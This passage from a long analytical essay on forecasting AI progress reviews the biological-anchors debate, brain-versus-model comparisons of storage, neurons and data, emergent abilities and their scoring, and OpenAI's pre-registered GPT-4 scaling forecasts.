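nostalgebraist replied that ordinary prose is also a long series of choices, yet its quality had improved smoothly. An odd word seldom ruins a paragraph, and even small models rarely choose a fatal one. The jump should appear only in tasks where the success rate per step happens to pass through the critical range. He allowed that this might explain arithmetic.

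They still disagreed about the process inside the model. janus had found that GPT-3 sorted lists of five whole numbers correctly 28 per cent of the time from a plain description, 50 per cent with ten examples, and 76 per cent when the prompt looked like Python documentation and contained no examples. janus took this to show that the model had learned to sort but could not always use the skill. nostalgebraist suspected that it had no sorting procedure, only compressed memories of many programming tutorials, whose average usually put a short list in order. On his account, models could keep getting better at imitating reasoning for a long time before they had to reason.

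The scores alone cannot settle this, but a forecaster may not need to settle it. The table supports janus on whether larger models will do new kinds of task, and nostalgebraist's doubt still holds mainly as a claim about cognition. To predict whether the next model can finish a job, a forecaster needs its error rate per step, regardless of what causes the errors.

### The quantities that a brain does not supply

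Yudkowsky's target was the date of human-level AI. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argues through invented conversations with Moravec and with Open Philanthropy. He says that the date depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available each year
- how much people know about building minds
- how much computing power a mind requires at each level of that knowledge

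Forecasters can plot the first but have no graph of the second or the third. The brain gives them a single data point, the amount of computation needed by a design that evolution found. He compares Moravec to a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

Moravec forecast computing power well. He expected supercomputers to reach 10¹³ operations a second, his 1988 estimate for the brain, by about 2010, long before cheap computers would. Yudkowsky reckons they did so in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive then.

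Yudkowsky thinks the explanation that Moravec forgot training compute is hindsight, because most AI programs of 1988 had no training phase that needed much compute. Even in 2007, the leading entry in a well-known contest to predict film ratings averaged 107 separate models. Nobody then had a standard way to get better answers from one model by giving it much more compute. The ability gained from each operation depends on the method, and the important methods had not yet appeared.

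Cotra allowed for better methods by assuming that the compute required would halve every two to three years. Yudkowsky points out that, at this rate, the techniques of 2006 could have played professional-level Go with only 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program of a decade later. He finds this absurd because those techniques could not have used the extra compute. The example is good, but Cotra treated breakthroughs, which make an impossible training run feasible, separately from steady progress. The example counts against her halving rate only if she meant that rate to cover breakthroughs too.

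### Twenty watts

The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI should have arrived once engineers could supply a computer with that much power, because brains and chips use energy so differently. Yudkowsky argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation only seems more reasonable because people know less about it. Not knowing how the brain computes or how a future machine will compute does not establish a link between the two.

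He does claim to know the direction of one difference. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain must do quick work in roughly 100 consecutive steps, using enormous numbers of cells in parallel. A chip can perform a billion steps one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse is not generally true. From this he infers that a well-designed mind would need fewer operations than a brain.

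Karnofsky answered that he would take watts seriously too if AI systems had steadily improved as they used more power, reached insect-like abilities at about an insect's power, and begun to see and recognise speech as they approached the human brain's. AI abilities have improved with computation in roughly this way. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay added that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude while the human effort going into AI had grown by only a few, so a forecast should give compute the most attention.

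These are good reasons to follow the growth of compute, but weaker reasons to expect anything in particular when it reaches the estimate for the brain. Even if performance keeps rising with compute, it could match a person's at a thousandth of that amount or at a thousand times it.

### Does the brain at least give an upper bound?

Karnofsky mainly defended the anchors as bounds on the date, not precise estimates of it. Yudkowsky replied that a brain-sized network gives an upper bound only if a network of that design can be as intelligent as a person. He suspected that the GPT design, enlarged to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level one would expect of GPT-4. This objection does not apply to the evolution anchor, because evolution did produce people.

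Karnofsky didn't insist on the exact GPT design. He thought that something fairly close to it would probably work, given decades of further invention. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he turned the bounds into probabilities of transformative AI:

| By | His estimate | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
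| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

He agreed that the method assumes compute is the only obstacle and that training works by brute trial and error, and he expected neither to be true. The numbers therefore also depend on his judgement of what researchers can achieve in 40 or 80 years. Yudkowsky could accept all of these ranges and still say that the comparison with the brain had contributed little to them.

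His imagined opponents point out an inconsistency in his own position. If Cotra's median of about 2050 is uninformative, he can't also say that it is predictably too late. He concedes that there is "some justice" in this, and replies that the method gives very little information about the date and that he separately expects human-level AI sooner. He gives no median year of his own. The argument for an earlier date is that many clever people are looking for methods that need less computation, which is plausible but unrelated to his objection to forecasting from biology.

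### Averaging the anchors

Yudkowsky argues that spreading the weight over six anchors, as Cotra did, doesn't improve the forecast. He imagines a law by which the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were true, nobody would know today's figure, and combining five ways of guessing it, each with wide error bars, would still produce nonsense. Even a wide distribution, he says, can imply a confident prediction. One with a median 50,000 years away is very uncertain in one sense, yet it implies near-certainty that nothing will happen for 1,000 years.

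The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, took both sides seriously. He illustrated Yudkowsky's worry with a Victorian who notices that the moon travels through space and so expects spaceships once ships are as big as the moon. But he was struck that four of Cotra's six models gave dates within 20 years of 2050, even though her raw figures for compute spanned 17 orders of magnitude. When he changed her weights and several growth rates to suit his own opinions, the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. Some of his changes made the date earlier and others made it later, so they partly offset each other, and the small shift is weaker evidence that the forecast is robust than it seems.

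The models agree on dates because they all use the same conversion from compute to years, so an error in that conversion would make all of them wrong. Cotra assumed that the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, the compute required halves every two to three years, and spending doubles every two years. Together these multiply the compute a developer can effectively afford by about 2.5 a year, or tenfold every two and a half years. An error of a factor of 1,000 in an anchor therefore moves the date by only about eight years, or twelve once spending stops growing. nostalgebraist, who also criticised Cotra's report, similarly complained that an elaborate model rested on one or two assumptions about growth.

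In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) revisited the dispute and wrote that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that keeping only a human-sized brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. He attributed the late date mainly to Cotra's low estimate of algorithmic progress. In his view, no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected had appeared by then, but Yudkowsky's reason for an earlier date, that either deep learning would succeed quickly or people would find something better, had proved sound. Alexander could not tell whether the averaging had worked as intended or by luck.

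A critic replied to him the same year by explaining when rough estimates work. A Fermi estimate multiplies several guesses to approximate a quantity that nobody has measured. If five guesses are each off by a factor of two, in random directions, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically off by a factor of about 4.7. But if one guess is off by a factor of a million, the product will be off by roughly that much too. The method therefore needs every guess to be roughly right, and horizon length, Cotra's largest source of uncertainty, is far too uncertain to meet that condition.

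The critic accepted averaging when several methods measure the same thing with some noise, or when someone is choosing between sensible possibilities. But the critic took the evolution anchor, in which nematode worms do most of the computing, as a sign that the process producing the possibilities had lost touch with reality. A prime minister would not be reassured by an economist whose growth forecast allowed for both the Second Coming and the arrival of helpful aliens, even if the two cancelled out. The comparison is unkind to Cotra, who gave the evolution anchor only 10 per cent and regarded it as a high estimate, but it identifies the flaw in Alexander's defence. Showing that the extremes cancel adds no support for the central anchor, which Yudkowsky also objected to.

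### What would change their minds

nostalgebraist asked for tests that put food at the end of the maze. Researchers could train a small addition on top of a frozen language model, or let a game-playing agent use the model to understand text, so that the model's knowledge is drawn out as fully as possible. To count against him, a large model would have to master a hard task at which a small one, given the same help, stays at chance. Without the small model's result, he could always say that the ability had been there in a noisy form, because even GPT-2 sometimes wrote a passage that sounded like reasoning.

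Yudkowsky wanted bold predictions about the near future. He thought a model good enough to produce a date like 2050 should also yield specific predictions about the years before it, and he did not believe that anyone had used such methods to foresee the AI of 2020. The evidence he asked for would be a series of correct, dated predictions made from a biological model without hindsight, rather than impressive new abilities, which he expected anyway.

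However, Yudkowsky was in one respect more pessimistic than nostalgebraist about the next language model. He suspected that the GPT design's loss would soon stop falling, while nostalgebraist expected it to keep falling but bring little that was new. A larger model whose loss stayed on the curve would be evidence against Yudkowsky's guess but not against nostalgebraist's.

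## How far a language model can be compared with a brain

Yudkowsky rejected forecasts based on comparing brains with computers, but parts of the comparison can be measured. Researchers have estimated how much information a synapse and a parameter can store, counted the neurons of elephants and whales, and compared activity inside language models with brain recordings of people reading the same sentences.

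### Is a parameter like a synapse?

Developers often store a parameter as a 16-bit number, but a trained network cannot use all 16 bits. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small GPT-style models on random sequences, which contain no pattern and so can only be memorised. As the dataset grew, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers raised the average limit only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) gives about 2 bits per parameter for models trained on artificial facts, with each fact presented 1,000 times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises the estimates from such research as 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

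Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated how much information a synapse can store. They reconstructed a 6 by 6 by 5 micrometre piece of rat hippocampus and looked for pairs of synapses that one nerve fibre had made on the same branch of the same cell. Both synapses in a pair have received the same signals, so any difference between them shows how imprecisely the brain sets a synapse's strength. The researchers used size as the measure of strength. In 17 pairs, some of them from two other animals, the two synapses were nearly identical, with a typical variation of 8 per cent, while synapses in general varied in size by a factor of 60. With that range and precision, a synapse could have about 26 distinguishable strengths, or 4.7 bits. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*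 reports a lower range of 1.9 to 3.4 bits, based on several mammalian brains and a different method of calculation.

The similar figures for a parameter and a synapse are weak support for treating the two as equals, because they measure different things. The synapse's figure is what an observer could read from it with a microscope, while the parameter's is what the network could reproduce. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* emphasizes this difference, since a brain has to retrieve what it stores through the firing of its cells. A 16-bit parameter would hold 16 bits if measured the way the synapse was, and a synapse might hold much less than 4.7 bits if measured by what the brain can retrieve.

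The brain's wiring may also store information. In a dense network, every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, so the existence of a connection carries no information. The brain connects only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs of neurons and can grow or remove synapses. Picking one target out of 20 billion cortical neurons takes log₂(2 × 10¹⁰), or about 34 bits, which is seven times the information Bartol and colleagues found in a synapse's strength. But a neuron can't connect to most of those targets, because development largely fixes which regions connect. *Cellular computation and cognition* gives a theoretical figure of 10²⁰ bits for the wiring of the human cortex, but only 10¹¹ bits if each of 10¹⁰ neurons can connect to or disconnect from just ten others. The lower figure is a thousandth of a bit for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses.

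A third difference is that artificial networks reuse their weights. A language model applies the same parameters to every token, whereas a synapse acts only on the signals that pass through it. Similarly, a convolutional network, for many years the standard design for recognising images, slides one small set of weights over the whole picture, while the visual cortex has separate cells for each part of the visual field. Reusing weights may explain some of the gap that puzzled Millidge, whose estimate for vision was far larger than the best image classifiers.

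The following comparison of the brain with GPT-3 uses two defensible sets of assumptions. It ignores the reuse of weights, for which there is no agreed conversion factor.

| | Assumptions favouring the model | Assumptions favouring the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Bits in a synapse's strength | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| Bits in its choice of target | 0 | 34 |
| Brain's storage (bits) | 1.9 × 10¹⁴ | 3.9 × 10¹⁶ |
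| Bits per parameter | 3.6 | 2 |
| GPT-3's storage (bits) | 6.3 × 10¹¹ | 3.5 × 10¹¹ |
| Brain as a multiple of GPT-3 | 300 | 110,000 |
| Parameters needed to match the brain | 5 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹⁶ |

The answer changes by a factor of more than 300. If the forecaster then counts only Millidge's language areas, with 400 billion synapses, instead of the whole brain, the brain is only 1.2 times the size of GPT-3 under the assumptions in the first column. The full range is therefore five orders of magnitude. At the low end, a successor to GPT-3 would pass the human mark with a small increase in size, while at the high end it would need five tenfold increases.

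In a 2023 interview with MIT Technology Review, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and a large language model at most a trillion, yet GPT-4 holds hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. He suggested that the models might have a better learning algorithm than people do.

Hinton's observation is strong evidence against the view that a model needs 10¹⁴ parameters to know as much as a person. The inference about the algorithm is weaker, because people are short of experience while models are short of parameters. A person has about 100,000 synapses for every second of the first 32 years of life, and so has little need to store knowledge compactly. GPT-3 was trained on nearly two tokens per parameter, and a more recent model that Morris and colleagues mention, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens,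 was trained on almost 1,900. Training on that much data per parameter forces a network to compress what it learns. Hinton was also counting the kind of knowledge that people write down, and many of a person's synapses deal with seeing, moving and remembering their own life.

### Did size make humans different?

Branwen borrowed the idea that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, which the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has defended with cell counts. Her method, the isotropic fractionator, turns brain tissue into a liquid suspension of cell nuclei. A stain marks the nuclei that belong to neurons, and researchers count them in small samples of the liquid.

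Elephants are an obvious test because their brains are about three times as heavy as ours. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted the cells in half the brain of one adult male African elephant and doubled the result.

| Animal | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 16.3 billion | fractionator, average |
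| Chimpanzee | | about 8 billion | estimate |
| Gorilla and orangutan | | about 9 billion | estimate |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion | fractionator, one animal |
| Minke whale | 57 billion | 3.2 billion | fractionator, one animal |
| Minke whale, earlier count | | 12.8 billion | stereology |
| Long-finned pilot whale | | 37.2 billion | stereology, ten animals |

The elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, but 97.5 per cent of them are in the cerebellum. Its cortex weighs twice as much as a human one but has a third as many neurons. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues concluded that human ability correlates with the number of neurons in the cortex, not in the whole brain. They speculated that the elephant needs its enormous cerebellum to control its trunk.

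This explanation is plausible, but the researchers offered it after counting the elephant's neurons. Herculano-Houzel had earlier proposed that the total number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum was the best guide to cognitive ability, and by that measure elephants should far surpass humans. The researchers had good anatomical reasons for then leaving out the cerebellum, but a forecaster who can choose the relevant part of the brain after seeing what the animal can do will usually find one that fits.

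Pilot whales are a harder case because their large neuron count is for the cortex itself. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) used stereology, a method of counting cells in small, randomly placed samples of intact tissue and scaling up by volume. They estimated that each of ten animals had between 29 and 46 billion neurons, on average almost twice the human number, and concluded that the human count cannot explain why people are cleverer than whales. They counted an average of 198 neurons per animal, so each counted neuron represented nearly 190 million, but they put the sampling error at only 8 per cent.

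Herculano-Houzel's group disputes such counts. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, put every piece of one half-brain through the fractionator and found 3.2 billion cortical neurons, a quarter of what an earlier team had counted by stereology. They suspect the earlier teams took too few samples. The group had already predicted from the brains of hoofed mammals, the whales' closest relatives on land, that a pilot whale would have only about 3 billion cortical neurons.

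The new count casts doubt on the pilot whale as a counterexample but doesn't rule it out, because nobody in this dispute has yet used the fractionator on a pilot whale's cortex. If stereology overcounted pilot whales' cortical neurons by the same factor of four, they would have about 9 billion, fewer than people but as many as gorillas. For the true number to be 3 billion, stereology would have had to overcount by a factor of twelve. Human counts vary too. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies of the human cortex with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons, a spread as wide as the supposed gap between people and chimpanzees.

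*Beyond scaling* (Werbos and Wack, 2026), a perspective article in a neuroscience journal, argues that brains did not gain new abilities just by adding more of the same tissue. Werbos and Wack describe four brain designs, those of rodents, primates, humans and cetaceans, and call the differences between them "architectural". They say each design has its own way of sending feedback through the brain and of supplying the energy this takes. They attribute the step from rodents to primates to a change in wiring that allowed animals to learn by watching others. For the step to humans, they cite measurements of one type of cortical neuron in ten mammal species, from a shrew to humans. In nine of the species, larger neurons have more ion channels, the pores that carry a cell's electrical currents, relative to their surface area. Human neurons have far fewer than this pattern predicts, and Werbos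 and Wack suggest that the energy saved is used for long-distance connections.

They also explain why increasing size alone requires disproportionately more resources. Across 59 mammals, the volume of white matter, the brain's long-distance cabling, grows as the volume of grey matter raised to the power 1.23. A brain with twice the grey matter therefore needs about 2.3 times the cabling. They see a similar problem in transformers, where the computation needed to compare every token with every other grows with the square of the text's length. The analogy is loose, because this growth comes from processing longer text, not from adding parameters.

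The ion-channel result is evidence that the human brain is not simply a larger monkey brain. It shows that human neurons are built differently, but not that this difference produced language or reasoning. The cetacean level is the least certain of the four levels, as Werbos and Wack admit, because nobody has recorded activity inside a whale's brain during complex behaviour. They also cite the count of 37 billion neurons without mentioning that this count has been challenged.

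Their remarks about culture may matter more to a forecaster. Much of the difference between people and other animals may come from what people learn from one another, which in a language model corresponds to training data more than to size. IQ scores rose by about 30 points during the twentieth century, while the brain did not change biologically. Six months of reading lessons measurably change the brains of illiterate adults. On one test of remembering the positions of numbers, a young chimpanzee beat untrained human adults.

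### Do models and brains represent language alike?

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf and colleagues, 2021) compared 43 language models with brain recordings from people who read sentences or listened to stories. The recordings came from brain scanners or from electrodes on the surface of the brain. The researchers gave each model the same text, fitted a linear formula to predict a person's brain activity from the model's activations, and tested the formula on text left out of the fit. Because brain recordings are noisy, they measured each score against the highest score the noise would allow. For responses to sentences, the best models came close to 100 per cent of that limit. Models that were better at predicting the next word also matched the brain better, while scores on other language tasks had little relation to the match.

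Caucheteux and King (2022), in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, scanned 102 people as they read 400 separate sentences. They compared the scans with models that varied in design and training. How closely a model matched the brain responses depended mainly on how well it predicted words from their context. Together, the two studies suggested that models might grow more brain-like as their loss fell.

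AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, tested that forecast on models of eight sizes, at 34 points in a training run of 300 billion tokens. The models' match with the brain's language network followed their grasp of grammar more closely than their knowledge and reasoning, which kept improving. Larger models no longer had a reliable advantage once the researchers controlled for the greater number of activations available to predict brain responses. Once models predicted words better than people do, further improvement no longer went with a closer match. These results fit the division between language and thought that Mahowald and colleagues described.

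The near-perfect score of 2021 is also weaker evidence than it first seemed. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi et al., 2024) showed that random splits had put neighbouring sentences in both the training and test data. Brain activity drifts slowly, so sentences read close together produce similar recordings whatever they mean. A trivial measure of closeness in time predicted the recordings better than the language models did. AlKhamissi and colleagues used stricter tests and found that models still had room to improve.

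Even a perfect match between a model and the brain would not show how the brain learns. Suppose the visual cortex worked like a convolutional network, which reuses the same weights across an image, but engineers had only built networks without this reuse. Their networks would still learn many of the same features as the cortex, because both would learn from images of the same world, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the brain was designed like their networks. The two would differ mainly in how many examples they needed and how they handled unusual images.

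In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues reported that the organisation of a trained language model resembles a global workspace. Global workspace theory proposes that specialised parts of the brain do most of their work separately, and that a shared workspace with limited capacity makes selected information available to all of them. If the resemblance is sound, ordinary training can produce an arrangement that neuroscientists proposed for the brain, and Byrnes and others cannot assume that a model lacks every mechanism its designers did not build in. One reason for caution is that some versions of the theory rely on signals that travel back and forth between brain regions, while a transformer passes information forward through its layers for each token. A structure that shares information within a model could also be useful without giving the model anything like human awareness or lasting memory.

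### Do they learn from similar amounts of data?

A child hears roughly 100 million words by the age of 18, and GPT-3 was trained on about 2,000 times as many. The 8-billion-parameter model's 15 trillion training tokens amount to some 11 trillion words, or 100,000 times as many as the child hears. Models have become more capable while the gap between the number of words they are trained on and the number a person hears has widened.

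One explanation is that the brain is simply a much larger network, and that larger networks need less data. The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, with the corrected constants, allows a rough check. Take a network with 10¹⁴ parameters, one for each synapse, and train it on the 140 million or so tokens that the child hears:

L = 1.82 + 482/(10¹⁴)^0.348 + 2,085/(1.4 × 10⁸)^0.366 ≈ 1.82 + 0.01 + 2.18 ≈ 4.0

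That is far worse than the 2.01 nats predicted for GPT-3. Almost all of the network's avoidable error comes from the shortage of data, so making it larger would hardly help. Even the 1.6 billion words that the tireless reader gets through by 18 would lower the loss only to about 2.6. Hoffmann's team fitted the formula to much smaller models and much larger datasets, so the individual numbers are not very reliable. But if the formula holds even approximately, making a transformer as large as a brain does not make it as data-efficient as a human.

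The experiments on memorisation support the same conclusion. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised passages until their capacity was full, and only then learned patterns they could reuse. Branwen had guessed something similar when he called networks lazy. Words never come close to filling a brain. Even at a generous 100 bits per word, everything a child hears by 18 would take up less than a ten-thousandth of the lower estimate of the brain's storage. Children still learn the grammar, although a transformer with that much spare capacity could memorise every sentence instead.

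Children also get information by seeing, touching, acting and asking questions. They inherit some from evolution too, but the whole human genome holds only about 1 per cent as much information as GPT-3's parameters, if each parameter stores 3.6 bits.

The gap counts against the view that ability follows size. The reader who blamed GPT-4.5's poor generalisation on its small size expected a few more orders of magnitude to fix it, but the scaling law supports this only if the data grow as well. Cannell's rule multiplies computation by time, so a large brain can make up for a short period of learning, which avoids part of the difficulty. The formula above allows this trade only within limits, and a human childhood is well outside them.

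Branwen's strong scaling hypothesis does not require models to learn from as little data as people do, so their need for more data does not refute it. But it depends on developers continuing to find data, and it gives less reason to expect abilities for which few examples exist, such as knowing the habits of a particular office.

The best evidence that language models lack a mechanism people have is that people learn far more from each word. Byrnes and Sutskever both start from that fact. But the gap does not identify the mechanism, or show that an ability is out of reach when a developer can supply 100,000 times the data. Yudkowsky can cite the gap as further support for his objection to brain comparisons.

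### Which forecasts these findings support

The storage measurements show that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so we can estimate how many additional obscure facts a larger successor could store. *Physics of Language Models* calculates that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that memorising every fact in the database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Both forecasts rely on experiments with models and don't depend on any measurements of the brain.

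Primate species with more cortical neurons tend to be more able, so it is reasonable to expect a well-designed network to do more when it is larger. But neuron counts do not show the size at which language or planning appears, and they cannot separate the effect of size from that of the changes in cells and culture that accompanied larger brains.

The similarity between models and brains is a reason to expect that a network trained to predict words will handle grammar and wording in a partly human way, as GPT-2 already did to some extent. It does not show that a model as large as a brain will be as capable as one. If small models can represent sentences about as much like a brain as large models do, this similarity cannot explain why the large models are more capable.

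The data gap supports the most specific of the four forecasts, which is that the next model should improve most where text or practice problems are plentiful and least where a newcomer has to learn from a few examples. If a later model of any size mastered an unfamiliar job from a few weeks of ordinary experience, that would be strong evidence that its developers had changed how it learns.

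## How well the abilities of larger models can be predicted from smaller ones

A smaller language model resembles its successor much more closely than a brain does. Developers can train a series of small models with the same design on the same kind of text, test each one, fit a curve to the results, and extend it to the size they plan to build next. Loss, which measures a model's error in predicting text, has followed such curves well. Scores on individual tasks have often seemed to jump unexpectedly, and researchers disagree about whether the jumps come from the models or from the scoring method.

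### Abilities that seemed to come from nowhere

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which small models did no better than guessing and the largest did far better. They called these abilities emergent. A forecaster who had only the small models' scores would have predicted that the largest models would also do no better than guessing.

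| Ability | Model family | Training compute at which it appeared (FLOP) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding eight-digit numbers by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 40 million |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² | 13 billion |
| Solving word problems better by writing out the reasoning | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10²³ | 68 billion |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
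| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 5 × 10²³ | 280 billion |
| Telling whether a word has the same sense in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion |

The thresholds at which abilities appear span more than four orders of magnitude and differ between model families. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 rose above chance at 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA only at 68 billion. Wei and colleagues warn that better training data could lower a threshold, so the sizes in the table are not fixed requirements.

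Flat scores among smaller models can mislead about what larger ones will do, as they did on the Word in Context test. GPT-3 failed this test, and Brown and colleagues suggested that the cause might be its design, which processes text in only one direction. They proposed training a model of similar size that processes text in both directions. But Google's PaLM, which had the same one-directional design as GPT-3, rose well above chance when it was scaled from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters. The idea that GPT-3 lacked a necessary mechanism was wrong in this case, but the smaller models' scores would not have shown this.

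Not every task behaves this way. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, nostalgebraist had noticed both steady and sudden gains. BIG-Bench's creators proposed a separate measure for each pattern, "linearity" for steady gains and "breakthroughness" for sudden ones, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025).

### How a strict scoring rule produces a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that most of the reported jumps come from how answers are scored. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and a model gets each digit right with probability p, with independent errors. It then gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. LeCun and janus applied the same formula to long texts. In the following example, the model's loss on each digit halves with every tenfold increase in size.

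| Relative size | Loss per digit (nats) | Chance that a digit is right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 4.0 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 2.8 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 1.6 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 0.9 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.5 | 61% |

The loss and the number of wrong digits both change gradually as models get larger. But the share of completely correct answers is close to zero for the two smallest models and then rises steeply. A short test makes this rise look even more abrupt. The smallest model gets about one answer in 3,000 right, so it will almost certainly score zero on a test of 100 sums.

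Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on the four GPT-3 models then publicly available, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Accuracy on whole answers jumped as model size increased, but the same outputs improved smoothly when the researchers instead counted how many tokens they would have to change, add or remove to correct each answer. Extra test questions showed that even the smallest model did better than chance.

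"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" then examined BIG-Bench, which has 39 preferred scoring rules. More than 92 per cent of the jumps that Wei had labelled by hand appeared under just two of them. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. The paper also produced jumps on purpose. A network that classified handwritten characters improved steadily with size, but its ability seemed to appear suddenly when it got credit only for classifying several characters in a row correctly.

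The handwriting experiment shows that a scoring rule can create a jump by itself, but it doesn't show that scoring explains every jump. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities. They also point out that BIG-Bench gave researchers many chances to find a jump by accident, since it has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules for each and about ten model families, or nearly 90,000 combinations.

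### What the argument leaves standing

People who use a model usually need the whole answer to be correct. A payment with one wrong digit out of five is a wrong payment, and a program with one bad line may not run. So the jump in the last column of the example matters to them, even if nothing changes suddenly inside the network.

If the share of digits that small models get right rises steadily with size, a forecaster can extrapolate that share to a larger model and raise it to the fifth power to estimate how often the model will get all five digits of an answer right. This method works when a task divides into steps, someone can score each step, and the errors are close to independent. Arithmetic meets these conditions far better than legal argument does.

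Wei and colleagues had considered the scoring explanation a year earlier and found it incomplete. In support of it, they found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, small models' loss on the correct answers improved while their scores stayed near chance. But they also found jumps on tasks where the model makes a single choice, so small errors could not accumulate over a series of steps.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the probabilities that models give to the wrong answers. On a four-option question, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 35 per cent gets the point if the other three have 25, 22 and 18 per cent, but not if one of them has 40 per cent. A forecaster therefore has to know how the probability of every answer, right or wrong, will change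 with model size.

Some jumps also remain when the scoring rule changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models' scores with their loss instead of their size, using MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and C-Eval, another multiple-choice test. Performance stayed flat until loss fell below a certain level and then improved. The pattern was the same for the probability of the correct answer and for the Brier score, which is the squared error of all the predicted probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues had found that LaMDA's jumps vanished under the Brier score. The two studies used different models and tasks, so both results can be right.

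A threshold in loss would be useful to forecasters, because loss is what people predict best. But researchers can locate the threshold only after a model has crossed it.

In 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, and interprets them as a sign that the model reorganises internally. However, these measures describe the model's text, and they can change suddenly without the model gaining a new ability. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the dispute also depends on what a score shows about mastery of a task.

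### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

Researchers drew most of the curves in this dispute for models that already existed. OpenAI, however, forecast some of GPT-4's results before it had them, and its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how those forecasts turned out.

To forecast loss, OpenAI fitted a formula with a floor, much like the one from Hoffmann and colleagues:

L(C) = a × C^b + c

C is training compute, c is the floor, and a and b are fitted constants. The fit used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and measured the loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. The final loss was very close to the forecast.

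A second set of forecasts concerned HumanEval, a collection of problems that ask for short Python functions. The pass rate on a problem is the share of attempts that succeed. OpenAI assumed that

−(average of log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where α and k are positive constants. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It registered the forecasts before training finished. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and four of the other five were almost as good. On the easiest problems GPT-4 did worse than OpenAI had expected.

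This is a strong result, because OpenAI could not adjust the forecasts afterwards, but it is narrower than it seems. OpenAI forecast the average of the logarithms of the pass rates. If a model solves one problem in 10 per cent of its attempts and another in 90 per cent, its average pass rate is 50 per cent, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a pass rate of 30 per cent. OpenAI published graphs of these results but gave no errors in percentage points. It also restricted the formula to problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once in many attempts. OpenAI therefore predicted how reliably GPT-4 would write programs that much smaller models could already write occasionally, rather than predicting a new ability.

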